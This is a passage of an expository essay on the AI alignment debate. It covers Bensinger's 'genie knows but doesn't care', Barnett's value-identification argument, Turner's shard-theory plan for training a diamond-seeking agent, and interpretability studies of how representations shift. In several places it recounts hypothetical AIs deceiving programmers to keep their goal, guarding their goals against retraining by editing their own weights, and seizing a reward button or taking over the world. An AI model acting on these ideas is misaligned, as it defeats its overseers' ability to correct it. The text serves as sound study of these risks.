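Rob Bensinger had already replied to an earlier form of Loosemore's argument in 2013, with a phrase that became a slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

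Bensinger considered the obvious remedy of telling the AI to do what its programmers mean. The programmers have to put this instruction into the AI at the beginning, when it is still a simple program, which he called a seed. The seed is too limited to understand "do what I mean", and the programmers can't ask the future superintelligence how to write it, so they have to translate the phrase into criteria that the seed can use. If they get the criteria slightly wrong, the AI will end up with the wrong goal. By the time it is intelligent enough to see the mistake, it will judge any proposed correction by the goal it already has.

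He accepted that some code might make an AI care about its programmers' true intentions. Finding that code would solve the problem, but he thought this would take the same work that people had hoped to avoid by giving the instruction. MIRI's researchers compared the situation to contraception, since people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without concluding they should stop using condoms.

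Understanding may even make matters worse, by making it possible for a machine to deceive people about its goal. In a fable that Yudkowsky told in a 2016 talk, an AI that maximizes smiles suggests giving people heroin, so its programmers patch its goal. Its next idea is no better, but it now understands the programmers well enough to know that they would change its goal again if they found out. So it behaves reassuringly, and they become excited about how well it handles moral questions.

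Bensinger's argument depends on programmers fixing the goal before the machine comes to understand them. It also reads as though programmers could write a utility function for a general AI by hand, and Bensinger has since said that this part of the essay was confusing.

### What Barnett claimed

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 reopened the dispute. GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Some concluded that MIRI had been wrong to expect machines to misunderstand human values, and MIRI's defenders replied that it had never expected this.

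Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, tries to make a narrower claim. He warns at the top that he is not accusing MIRI of thinking that AIs wouldn't understand human values, and he agrees that MIRI always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care about them. His claim concerns a step between understanding and caring, which he calls the value identification problem. Solving it means having an explicit function that anyone can use to evaluate outcomes, with judgements close to those of ordinary people.

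An AI that understands human values needn't provide such a function, because it might lie or refuse to answer. GPT-4 did answer, in words people could read. Barnett thought it was "probably on a path towards" an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as a human. He did not say that GPT-4 had completely solved the problem or that it cared about maximizing human value.

He then argued that MIRI had presented this step as difficult. An instruction can fail because it doesn't capture what the speaker wants, or because the listener doesn't want to obey it, and he read MIRI's writings as treating both problems as hard. One of his examples was a talk by Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, about Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. The broom floods the room because Mickey's instruction to fill a cauldron left out other things he cared about, and Soares called this a fairly realistic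 depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should probably think alignment is somewhat easier than they had thought, and that the old argument from the complexity of human values now established less than it had seemed to. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Complexity of value*, had defined that idea in terms of an AI that must do right without observing humans any further once it is built, so its preferences need to contain a large amount of information from the start. Barnett read this as a good reason to have an AI learn human values instead of having people write them down, but not as showing that learning them is difficult.

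A year later, he admitted that his careless wording was partly why people had misread him, and he restated one of his main ideas without the dispute about MIRI. Around 2015, he wrote, many people interested in AI safety imagined an AI that would pursue its given goal literally, to a disastrous extreme. He thought this worry was misguided when applied to current language models, because they usually act on what their users mean.

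### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was always in shaping what the AI prefers. The complexity of human wishes matters because it means designers have to put more into the AI's preferences and can more easily get it wrong. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Even if the machine would need ball bearings, better ones shouldn't give anyone much more hope of building it.

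Barnett complained that this answered a claim he had explicitly disowned. Another commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* wrote that everyone agreed about what a superintelligence would understand, and that the disagreement was about what machines would understand before then. The evidence on this point favours Barnett's side. In 2010, someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he said he would try to remember the line. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

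He denied that this solved a major part of the problem. Programmers could always have connected an AI to a human and asked which outcomes were good, and nobody thought this would make the AI safe. One reply in the thread compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random phone number. The comparison is a little unfair, because a human on the phone is slow and can't follow every step of a machine's planning, while a language model can be consulted millions of times a day and might be built into the machine. But in both cases, the rest of the system still has to act on the answer.

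Bensinger also defended the smiley-face example. He said Yudkowsky chose smiles because a simple goal makes it easy to see what happens when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can, not because he thought machines would be too poor at language to be given a better goal. More complicated goals also tend to fail when pursued that hard, but how they fail is harder to foresee.

He interpreted the cauldron in the same way. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. When the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, it can still raise its expected score by adding water, which might make it 99.9% sure. It may understand the word "full" perfectly and know that Mickey wants a dry floor, but its score gives it no reason to stop.

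Some of the confusion came from MIRI's vocabulary. Bensinger recalled that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly adopted "value specification" as a name for the part of the alignment problem that would remain once somebody could make an AI reliably maximize diamonds, a part MIRI regarded as fairly small. On that account, most of the difficulty lies in the diamond case, where nobody is confused about what is wanted.

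### A function that reads descriptions

The passage that best supports Barnett is from Arbital. It describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the passage, such a function would probably solve the whole problem. Barnett saw GPT-4 as progress towards this function, at the level of an ordinary person's judgement.

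The Arbital function, however, takes the physical universe as its input, while GPT-4 takes a written description. A description of a hospital might say that every patient is smiling and reports no pain but leave out that the staff punish complaints, and even a good judge of descriptions would approve of it. Wentworth's example of the unreported mass graves works the same way. An AI that chose its actions to maximize GPT-4's approval would do well by producing descriptions that GPT-4 approved of, so it would again be pursuing a sign of what people want.

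The two sides also meant different things by "human values". One reader suggested that Barnett meant the answers people give when asked what they value or would do. Yudkowsky often meant the conclusions people would reach if they knew more and thought much longer. GPT-4 can supply the ordinary answers, and so can a random adult. Working out what people would conclude after long reflection might take new concepts and arguments, and the reader thought this was as hard as original scientific research.

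Barnett replied that the higher standard was unnecessary for an AI with a limited job. MIRI itself had recommended building such an AI first, and curing cancer without killing the patients requires less than a complete theory of the good. Yudkowsky had also written that by "alignment" he meant something as basic as an AI that doesn't kill everyone. This defence is reasonable as long as the jobs remain familiar.

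The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks the problem would remain. Setting aside whether a superintelligence would want to obey, he argues that it would probably have options no human could have dreamed of, to which human concepts would be "an awkward fit at best". As with the question of whether ending Terri Schiavo's life support was murder, some cases would fall outside anything people had ever had to classify, and even a model that had learned human judgements perfectly would have none to reproduce for them.

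### Principles as a training target

Barnett wrote about what could be done with a model's grasp of human values, and companies now use that grasp in training. Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI in December 2022. Its engineers write a list of principles in ordinary English, such as a request to prefer the less harmful answer. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it, and the engineers train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then use the scores to train the original model. In late 2024 OpenAI described a related method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering.

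This changes the situation in the smiley-face story considerably. Yudkowsky's designers had eleven labelled examples and had to hope that the machine would draw the boundary in the right place. Now trainers can write a short principle, and the model can interpret it using everything it has learned about the word "harmful" from an enormous amount of text, including cases the trainers never thought of. The order of events Bensinger described has also reversed, because the model understands English before anyone trains it to follow the principles. Engineers can consult a model that is merely good at reading, and don't need to ask a finished superintelligence about its seed.

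*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, claiming that people couldn't convey their intentions to a computer ten years ago and now can. For ordinary requests, this is hard to dispute. Molecular smiley faces are an imperfect test, since a model that rejects them may have read about them in Yudkowsky's essays. A fairer test would use something nobody is likely to have discussed, such as moss bred to grow in the shape of grinning mouths. A current model can explain why the moss isn't happy, which counts against one part of the argument, the claim that a machine trained on human examples will have the wrong concept of a smile.

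A machine can understand an intention without acting on it, though. Constitutional AI rewards answers that a judging model rates as consistent with the principles, so the model being trained could learn what the judge approves of instead of the principles, like the learner that settled on "person the trainers would call happy". This could happen even if the judge understands the principles very well.

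### Does understanding make caring more likely?

Understanding might still help, even if it isn't enough. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that an AI can know what honesty and harmlessness mean without being motivated by them, but argues that having such concepts very early makes them more likely to shape the AI's motives. This weakens the contraception analogy. Early humans had no concept of reproductive success, so natural selection couldn't aim their motives directly at it, whereas engineers training a language model can start from concepts it already has.

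Bensinger argued that this advantage may not be large, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI with a mistaken idea of chemistry will mix the wrong compounds and get bad results, which gives training something to correct. A mistaken goal needn't spoil the AI's chemistry. The commenter 1a3orn objected that trainers decide what gets punished, so they can penalize bad conduct as heavily as bad chemistry. Bensinger answered that an AI with some unrelated goal might also behave well if it believed that this would serve its goal, and then training would have nothing to punish.

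Better understanding makes human values easier to specify, but it does the same for other goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 50 bits of information to pick out "what people value" in a model's internal account of the world, and 45 to pick out "what the judge approves of". If training favours simpler goals by halving a goal's weight for each extra bit, the second goal starts out 32 times as likely as the first. In a more capable model, the two goals might take only 20 and 15 bits, and the second would still be 32 times as likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, and human values could turn out to be the simpler goal. But we can't learn the numbers from how well a model answers moral questions.

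Experience so far has been mixed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that networks trained only to predict text have remained predictors, with no sign of pursuing goals of their own, even as they have become much larger. It lowers the estimated probability that such training produces a goal-seeking agent from 5–10% to 1–5%. But a model that has read widely understands villains as well as honest people, and the main trouble in practice has come from misaligned personas, which are characters a model learns from its training text and can take on.

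Jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to break its own rules, help separate whether a model understands what was meant from whether that understanding steers what it does. A model may refuse to explain how to make a poison, then explain it when a user wraps the request in a story, and still correctly classify its own answer as harmful if someone asks. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post, who thought that current models do care about people's preferences to some degree, said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resisted jailbreaks without extra input and output filters. Such resistance would be evidence about what steers the model, which testing its understanding of smiles can't provide.

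## Could a diamond goal be taught by training instead of written down?

In the original diamond problem, programmers write the goal first and the agent learns about the world afterwards. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, reversed the order in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). His imagined agent first learns what diamonds are, much as a language model learns what "harmful" means. It is then trained with rewards to pursue them, without anyone writing a utility function.

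Like Yudkowsky, Turner chose diamonds to set aside the complexity of human values. In his story it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone, as long as it then makes diamonds rather than something only loosely connected with them. But he aims lower than Yudkowsky, for an agent that makes a great many diamonds, perhaps among other things. He calls a pure diamond maximizer "anti-natural" because he thinks it would be extremely hard to get an agent to settle on maximizing one familiar quantity. He doesn't present the story as a forecast. He thought language models were a more likely route to general AI than reward-trained robots, and he made up the details so that other people could point to the step where the plan fails.

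Turner describes the agent in terms of *shards*, which are tendencies that past rewards have strengthened and that influence decisions in particular situations. A person might want pretzels whenever they are near a bag of them and never think of them otherwise. According to *shard theory*, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope and others, the values of people and trained networks are made up of many shards. Teaching a robot to want diamonds would then mean training it to develop one strong diamond shard.

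### From recognising diamonds to approaching them

In the first stage, which uses no reward, engineers train a very large network to predict images, text and other data that include more diamonds than usual. The network then learns to control a robot body by copying recordings of people in a simulator, some of whom walk to a diamond because they want it. Turner expects the network to form a concept of diamond close to the human one, because such a concept helps it predict all this. He relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, as in Wentworth's example of trees.

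In the second stage, the trainers put the robot near a diamond and reward it for approaching. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the rewarded actions more likely. Turner expects the easiest adjustment to use what the network already has. Suppose one number inside the network already rises when a diamond is in view, and another makes the robot walk towards an object. Strengthening the connection between them would produce the rule "if there is a diamond, go to it".

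Rewarding the robot for approaching diamonds would also strengthen other rules, such as "go to gems" or "go to shiny things", so the trainers replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the robot for approaching those. The first five scenes in the table are based on Turner's list, and the last comes from an objection Wentworth raised in the comments.

| Scene | Trainers' response to an approach | Diamond rule | Gem rule | Shiny-thing rule | Small-thing rule | Rule for whatever trainers take to be a diamond |
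|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Reward | Go | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Sapphire | Penalty | Stay | Go | Go | Go | Stay |
| Five chairs | Penalty | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Large white shiny vase | Penalty | Stay | Stay | Go | Stay | Stay |
| Pebble | Penalty | Stay | Stay | Stay | Go | Stay |
| Convincing fake diamond | Reward, by mistake | Stay | Go | Go | Go | Go |

The first five scenes are enough to discourage the gem, shiny-thing and small-thing rules. This improves on the story of the tank detector, in which the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. Turner's trainers could also look inside the network for the features that respond to diamonds, and design scenes in which only the diamond feature matches the rewards. They might also put a label saying "diamond" under the stone, to make the robot's concept of diamond more active.

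He imagines between 50 and 1,000 trials of this kind, early enough that the robot doesn't know it is being trained. It therefore can't approach diamonds just to satisfy its trainers while wanting something else, so each reward acts on its real tendencies.

### Why Turner wants no definition

Turner thinks this avoids the usual questions about how pure a diamond has to be or which arrangements of atoms count, because the robot's diamond concept affects its decisions by degrees. The more strongly the network represents a diamond nearby, the more the robot favours approaching, so a typical diamond attracts it more than a doubtful one. If the same shard still guides the robot once it can make plans, the robot will steer towards futures that contain typical diamonds. Turner points out that some people come to want diamonds without anyone giving them an exact definition.

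This works for an agent that is content with typical diamonds. It can fill a warehouse with ordinary stones and never decide whether carbon-14 counts. A maximizer would look for the easiest object to make that still counts as a diamond, so the exact boundary would matter again, as it did for the nanoscale paperclips. Turner's plan therefore depends on his aiming for less than a maximizer. Even his agent might look for whatever activates its diamond concept most strongly, which needn't be a diamond. He argues that an agent that cares about diamonds would see no point in doing so, but whether learned concepts would stay accurate under that kind of search is a separate question.

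### A goal that grows with the world model

In the third stage, the robot gets harder tasks, such as winning simulated chess games and finding its way through real mazes, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. Rules that began as reflexes gradually connect to the robot's ability to plan. The trainers also offer it gambles, rewarding it for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds over a guaranteed two. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the robot to care about the expected number of diamonds, at least in situations like these.

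Throughout this stage, the network keeps learning about the world by predicting what it will see next. This could cause the trouble Yudkowsky foresaw, because the network may develop new concepts that describe the world better and stop using the one its goal refers to. Turner argues that rewards keep the old concept in use. When the robot solves a maze because it wanted the diamond at the end, its diamond concept helped earn the reward, so training strengthens that concept along with the decisions that depended on it. Training does little to strengthen a new concept that could have replaced it, because the robot already succeeds without it. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept.

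Turner's plan rests on a more general claim, that a learned goal develops together with the world model it uses. De Blanc's agent had a goal written in one model and had to translate all of it into another. Turner's agent would never face such a large change, because training would adjust the link between goal and concept after every small change in the model.

The comparison also suggests when the claim could fail. Someone who stops visiting can lose touch, and the rewards can maintain the link only while training continues and the tasks still depend on diamonds. The model might also change too much between visits. Turner's open questions include the case of an agent that believes it is a robot with a body and then discovers that it is a program running on many computers in a server farm. A shard that values being near diamonds would need a new meaning of "near", and nothing in its earlier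 rewards would have prepared it for the choice. This is the rebinding problem again, applied to the agent's idea of itself.

One commenter doubted the mechanism for another reason. Turner's mechanism depends on *path dependence*, meaning that what a network learns early shapes what it learns later. In a very large network, each update changes each connection only slightly, so the order in which it learns things may matter less. The network might strengthen every rule that fits its rewards instead of building on the one that formed first. The commenter thought it "too good to be true" that training would differ from ideal reasoning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that a mechanism can sound too good and still work, and that people may have the same useful property because of how their brains learn.

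He also cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that networks of different designs learn the examples in common image datasets, and in one text dataset, in much the same order. Larger networks first learn the examples that smaller ones learn, then learn more. This somewhat supports his hope that experiments on small networks will predict the early training of large ones. It is much weaker evidence that an early goal will last, because the study looked at the order in which networks learn to classify examples, and none of those networks had goals.

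### When the agent protects its own goal

In the fourth stage, the agent understands its own training. It notices that rewards change what it wants and can predict that some changes would make it care less about diamonds. An agent that mainly wants diamonds would avoid those changes, because a future version that cared less would make fewer diamonds. Turner thinks the agent would be better placed than people to solve this problem. It could read and alter its own weights, test changes on a copy, return to a saved version, or briefly set its learning rate to zero so that an unwanted update had no effect.

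By then the AI would have other shards. Turner expects one for gaining power, because power helps with nearly every task, and weaker ones for reward, games and human approval. They would sometimes get in each other's way. The AI might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss its only chance to get a hundred more, when it could have collected the hundred first and looked at the nearby one later. Since a better-organised agent would serve most of the shards better, they would in effect strike a bargain and merge into one stable utility function. In Turner's story, the strongest diamond shards dominate that bargain, and the AI takes over the world and makes a huge number of diamonds.

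At that point the agent's goal is fixed again because rewards no longer adjust it. If the agent later discovers that its model of physics was wrong, it has to rebind the goal to the new physics itself. It would be much better equipped for this than AIXI-atomic, which could only consider worlds of classical atoms, but it could no longer rely on its goal and world model developing together.

An agent that wants to keep its goal may also fail to keep it. One commenter compared the agent to a person who knows that opening a certain website will feed a habit they don't want, and sometimes opens it anyway.

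### Soares's objections

Nate Soares replied in October 2022 with several objections. His first was that training centred on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, he argued, the trainers would have to give it tasks that require thought, and the rewards would then promote goals related to thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

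Turner answered that his chess games and mazes already require thought, and that he doesn't mind if the robot ends up with other goals too. He also suggested that rewards might make the robot more capable than the people it had copied. Simple statistical formulas often predict better than human experts, who tend to notice the right factors but weigh them badly. Training might likewise keep the skills the robot had copied and improve its choice of when to use each one.

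Another commenter doubted that Turner's training method could take an AI much beyond human ability, because it needs a huge number of attempts. Turner conceded to a third commenter that a different method, which trains the AI mainly in simulation, would probably reach superintelligence sooner. He was trying to show that a simple method could work at all, so this objection matters more to a company racing to build advanced AI than to the argument about goals.

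Soares's second objection was that the agent would pick up many goals close to the intended one. It might come to like glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner asked why these goals would replace a diamond goal rather than exist alongside it. He agreed that getting the right shard to form was one of his main worries, but thought fairly simple measures could probably deal with it.

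Wentworth found most of the steps convincing but pressed the same point harder. He noted that nothing in the plan rewards the robot for creating new diamonds. A robot rewarded for closeness might even come to dislike faraway diamonds, and he suggested rewarding it for increasing the amount of diamond instead. Turner accepted that trainers could add this, but expected a shard for acquiring diamonds to lead the robot to manufacture them anyway. As an example, he wrote that he would like to see a swarm of solar collectors around a star, though he has never been rewarded for building one.

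Wentworth's main objection was that if a fake diamond fooled the trainers, rewarding the robot for it would favour the rule "whatever the trainers take to be a diamond", just as the mislabelled polite smiles favoured "person the trainers would call happy". Turner replied that the robot would have many other rewards, most of which wouldn't favour that rule. Similarly, Pope expected the robot to have many overlapping shards, and to prefer cut and polished stones to plain slabs of diamond because of how people think of diamonds.

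How much a few mistakes matter depends on how rewards strengthen shards. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rewards are for fakes, the same share of mistakes as in the smile example. If a shard gains one unit of strength for each reward it would have earned, the diamond shard and the lookalike shard end up almost equally strong. Wentworth thought it more likely that a shard's strength multiplies each time it predicts the reward correctly. If it doubles each time, the lookalike shard ends up 2²⁰, or about a million, times as strong. Turner thought errors like these had an effect closer to the first case. Neither had measurements to support his view. Wentworth added that multiplication was only one of several ways a lookalike could win.

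Soares's third objection was that a mixture of goals that works well in training may settle into something else when the agent starts to examine itself. He observed that people care enough about others that they probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, but they can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or to care about neither. The strength of each feeling beforehand doesn't determine which they choose.

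Turner replied that an agent that mostly chooses actions by how many diamonds they will produce wouldn't adopt a new goal that produces none. This holds if the diamond shard controls the agent's decisions while it reflects, which is part of what Soares doubted. An agent studying its own code has no diamond in front of it, and by Turner's account the shard for gaining power is also active in most situations. Turner expects the diamond shard to be active nearly everywhere because every task ends with a diamond. He accepts that reflection is a sensitive step and wants more work on it, including a mathematical theory of how such coalitions of values settle.

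Finally, Soares objected that Turner had answered an easier question. The diamond maximizer was meant to teach researchers to aim a mind reliably at one simple target, and a method that, with luck, produces some care for diamonds would teach them little about this. Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve that problem and that MIRI shouldn't have chosen it. He compared his plan to the advice "use deep learning" for recognising images, which turned out to be very useful even though it doesn't explain which features a network will learn.

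Pope went further on the podcast AXRP in 2023, when he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. He doubted that there is any way to align an AI with an arbitrary goal. He said that GPT-4 was trained to minimize its errors in predicting text but doesn't have that as its goal. He preferred to copy, as far as possible, the process by which people form their values. By analogy, a camera would reproduce a painting's visible surface more exactly than a human copyist, but the copyist might also reproduce the paint's texture and smell, even if nobody had thought to specify them.

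This is a reasonable argument for human values, because people can't list everything they care about. It is weaker for diamonds, because everyone knows what the result should be. Pope's doubt about arbitrary goals also suggests diamonds may be a harder test than they look, since people don't form values by receiving a diamond after every task.

Soares and Turner agree about more than their exchange suggests. Soares later explained that he, like Turner, expects the first powerful AIs to be made of loosely connected parts, with no single place where a goal is stored. He thinks they will organise themselves around some goal as they become more capable, and that by then they won't let anyone change it. He and Turner disagree about whether training can determine that goal in advance.

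### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

The dispute about label errors is the easiest to test. Researchers could train the same simulated robot four times, rewarding it for fakes in 0%, 1%, 2% and then 5% of trials, and after each run offer it a choice between a real diamond and a fake. If errors only add up, its preference should shift gradually toward the fake as the error rate rises. If they multiply, a few errors should be enough to make it choose the fake nearly every time.

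Researchers could also test for path dependence by teaching one robot about diamonds before chess and another about chess before diamonds, finishing with the same lessons for both, and seeing whether they still pursue different goals. Repeating this with larger networks would show whether the effect fades with size. Turner also thinks researchers could look inside existing networks to check whether the diamond concept forms and whether rewards attach to it, since both should happen early in training.

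Reflection is harder to test. Experimenters could ask a current agent to choose between versions of itself, but an agent that can't rewrite its own weights may resolve its conflicts differently from one that can. Turner thought answering this question would need a better theory of how values form. No experiment can show whether researchers ought to study pure maximizers, because that depends on whether an exact solution to an unrealistic problem would help with a realistic one.

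### Rewarding an agent for making someone smile

A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* asked whether one could tell the same story with "satisfy humans" in place of "approach diamond". Turner didn't expect that version to go well. He wrote that a useful AI would need a range of values, and that wanting to satisfy people would probably be a bad choice for its only value concerning them.

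He asked other researchers a closely related question that returns to the smiley faces. Someone watches a capable robot through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever it makes them smile. What happens after the robot becomes generally intelligent?

Turner expected the robot to have many tendencies tied to particular situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby, rather than to care only about smiles or only about reward. He thought the common answers, that the robot seizes the button or paralyses the person's face into a smile, assume too much about what the rewards would teach. He gave an 80% chance that it would be very hard to train an agent that settles on maximizing only familiar quantities like diamonds or happy people. Its final goals might also include something as odd as how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room. He thought something would probably go wrong,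 but he didn't know what.

Wentworth answered that training favours compact solutions. A network that has to succeed at many tasks can't store a separate habit for each situation, so it should learn a general way of solving problems and a fairly small set of simple goals. He guessed that even human values grow out of perhaps a few dozen simple ones. Other participants replied that a compact network could store one general procedure for choosing a goal to suit its circumstances, which would still look like many situational habits. Turner added that an agent would waste time if it searched for the best plan at every moment instead of remembering what had worked before.

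Another difficulty is that the reward comes after a chain of events. Something amuses the person, the person smiles, and the smile leads them to press the button. If these always happen together in training, the robot can't learn from the rewards which one to care about. It could equally well value amusing people, their smiles, the button, or something that usually comes earlier, such as getting people to look at it. It would make molecular smiley faces only if it came to value smiles and wrongly counted those shapes as smiles. One participant said he had repeated such stories as examples of bad outcomes that nobody yet knows how to rule out, and didn't expect them to come true.

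Others thought the button was the most likely choice for a network that had already read about reward, since even an early language model can explain that pressing it brings more reward than telling jokes. Turner replied that an agent can know a fact without being motivated by it. He knows his own brain has a reward system, but he doesn't live to activate it. He expects an agent to form a goal about diamonds before it has a clear concept of reward, so any shard for reward would start later and stay weaker.

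His argument is less secure for networks that receive their own past rewards as input. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, choosing between two levers. If someone swaps the levers' payoffs, the network pulls the wrong one about five times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen and training can no longer change it. It has learned to follow reward itself, rather than a habit that reward once strengthened. But there was nothing except reward to pursue in this task, so the example doesn't show what a network would do if it also had diamonds or people to care about.

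Some developers may deliberately make button presses the AI's goal and promise to press the button in return for good work. *Reward button alignment* predicts that people will be tempted to try this but calls it a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable AI would want to seize the button and wipe out humanity to keep anyone from turning it off. Until the AI could take the button, it would work hard for whoever held it, much as Bostrom's AI pleased its sponsor before it thought of using electrodes.

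## Do trained networks go through anything like the move from atoms to nuclei?

Turner's plan works only if the robot's diamond concept stays connected to its goal while the network goes on learning. Testing this means finding a case where an agent's way of representing something changes, as when nuclei replace indivisible atoms, and checking whether the behaviour that relied on the old representation adjusts.

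Suppose a commuter takes the number 12 bus to work every morning without thinking about it, and one night the bus company redraws all its routes. If she finds out which bus now passes her office, her habit has adapted to the change. If she boards the number 12 anyway, she ends up at the airport. We can't tell which she will do from the new timetable alone, so we also have to watch her.

In a neural network, the counterpart of the timetable is a *learned representation*, a pattern of internal activity that stands for some feature of the world. Training can change these patterns permanently by changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A long prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can change the patterns for as long as the prompt lasts.

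### An abrupt change in training

The best-known abrupt change during training is *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, and held back part of each table of answers for testing. One network got nearly all its training questions right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on questions it hadn't seen.

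In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what had happened inside a similar network that learned to add. The network first memorised the answers, then slowly built a general method that treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, and finally dropped the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only at that last stage, although the general method had been forming before then.

The network kept answering its training questions correctly throughout, even though the way it worked them out changed completely. This is mildly encouraging for a goal that training keeps rewarding, because training would have corrected any answer that went wrong. But nothing else in the network relied on the memorised answers. The case would have matched the diamond goal more closely if a second skill had been built on them.

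### New neighbours for familiar words

A model's concepts can also change abruptly within one prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long sequence of words by wandering from square to neighbouring square. Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B received only the sequence and had to continue it. Its knowledge of apples didn't help, so it had to learn from the sequence which words were next to "apple" on the grid.

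To see whether the model's representations had taken on the shape of the grid, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. Suppose that "apple", "car" and "bird" lie in a row, and that a single number represents each. If the numbers are 0, 9 and 1, the energy is 81 + 64 = 145. If they are 0, 1 and 2, it is 1 + 1 = 2. (It would be zero if all the words had the same representation, but the model kept them distinct.)

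As the sequence grew longer, the energy fell to its minimum. Shortly afterwards, the model's accuracy, meaning the total probability it gave to neighbours of the last word, began to climb steeply. Larger grids needed more context before the climb began. In another test the words formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer of the network, as might be expected of two fruits, but by a late layer they were almost at opposite ends, matching their positions on the ring.

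The results were different for words that already have a strong order. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week round a ring, the Monday-to-Sunday order still dominated the model's representations, and the new order appeared only in less prominent directions. Given enough context, the model did well on the task anyway. Dai thinks people treat physics similarly, keeping their everyday picture and using the new one when a task calls for it. A goal tied to the usual order of the days might well have survived this change, though the experiment didn't include such a goal.

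### A map the model can't use

In that experiment, accuracy rose on the same task that had produced the new representations. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could also use such representations for other tasks. They studied three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2, and confirmed that the grid appears in the models' internal activity. When the models only had to continue the sequence, they reliably chose valid words. When the sequence was in a user's message and the models had to give the next word in their reply, they struggled, even though the grid was at least as clear in their activity.

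In a second test, the models had to learn a rule from a few examples, such as "answer with the word two squares down", and apply it to a new word. Accuracy reached only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. Some models scored over 75% when the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word, so learning from examples was not the obstacle. The models' representations of the same words had also lost some of the grid structure by the time they reached the examples.

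GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

The models were like a newcomer who can walk to the shops but can't give anyone directions. This suggests that a concept the diamond agent has newly reorganised might not be available to every part of its network that needs it. The evidence is indirect, because Lepori and colleagues gave the models a new task after the representations had changed, whereas the diamond agent's goal dates from before the change.

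### When true and false swap places

A closer parallel to the commuter on the wrong bus comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded its activity as it read each possible answer. They then looked for a "factuality" direction, a weighted sum of that activity that is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones.

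They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a couple of wrong answers. The direction reversed, so that false answers scored higher than true ones. The direction had apparently been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers fitted a new direction using opposite-day examples as well, so that it would stay the same whether or not the model was told to answer backwards.

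The improved direction held for general science questions but still reversed for questions about the topic of a conversation. In one scripted conversation the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The model's answers changed too, with these percentages correct. The researchers asked about each topic only before and after the conversation on it.

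| Questions about | Before any conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's own identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The chakra result is the cleaner one, because people disagree about what a model should say about its own consciousness.

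A goal attached to the factuality direction would have begun to favour falsehoods about chakras, even though its formula had not changed. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing the model's activity along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They attributed the changes to role-play rather than to anything like a change of belief. When two copies of the model argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth with each speaker, while a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed them.

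They tested only a few conversations and measured the direction after the model had been given an answer, so they couldn't show that the direction caused the model's behaviour.

### What further training leaves in place

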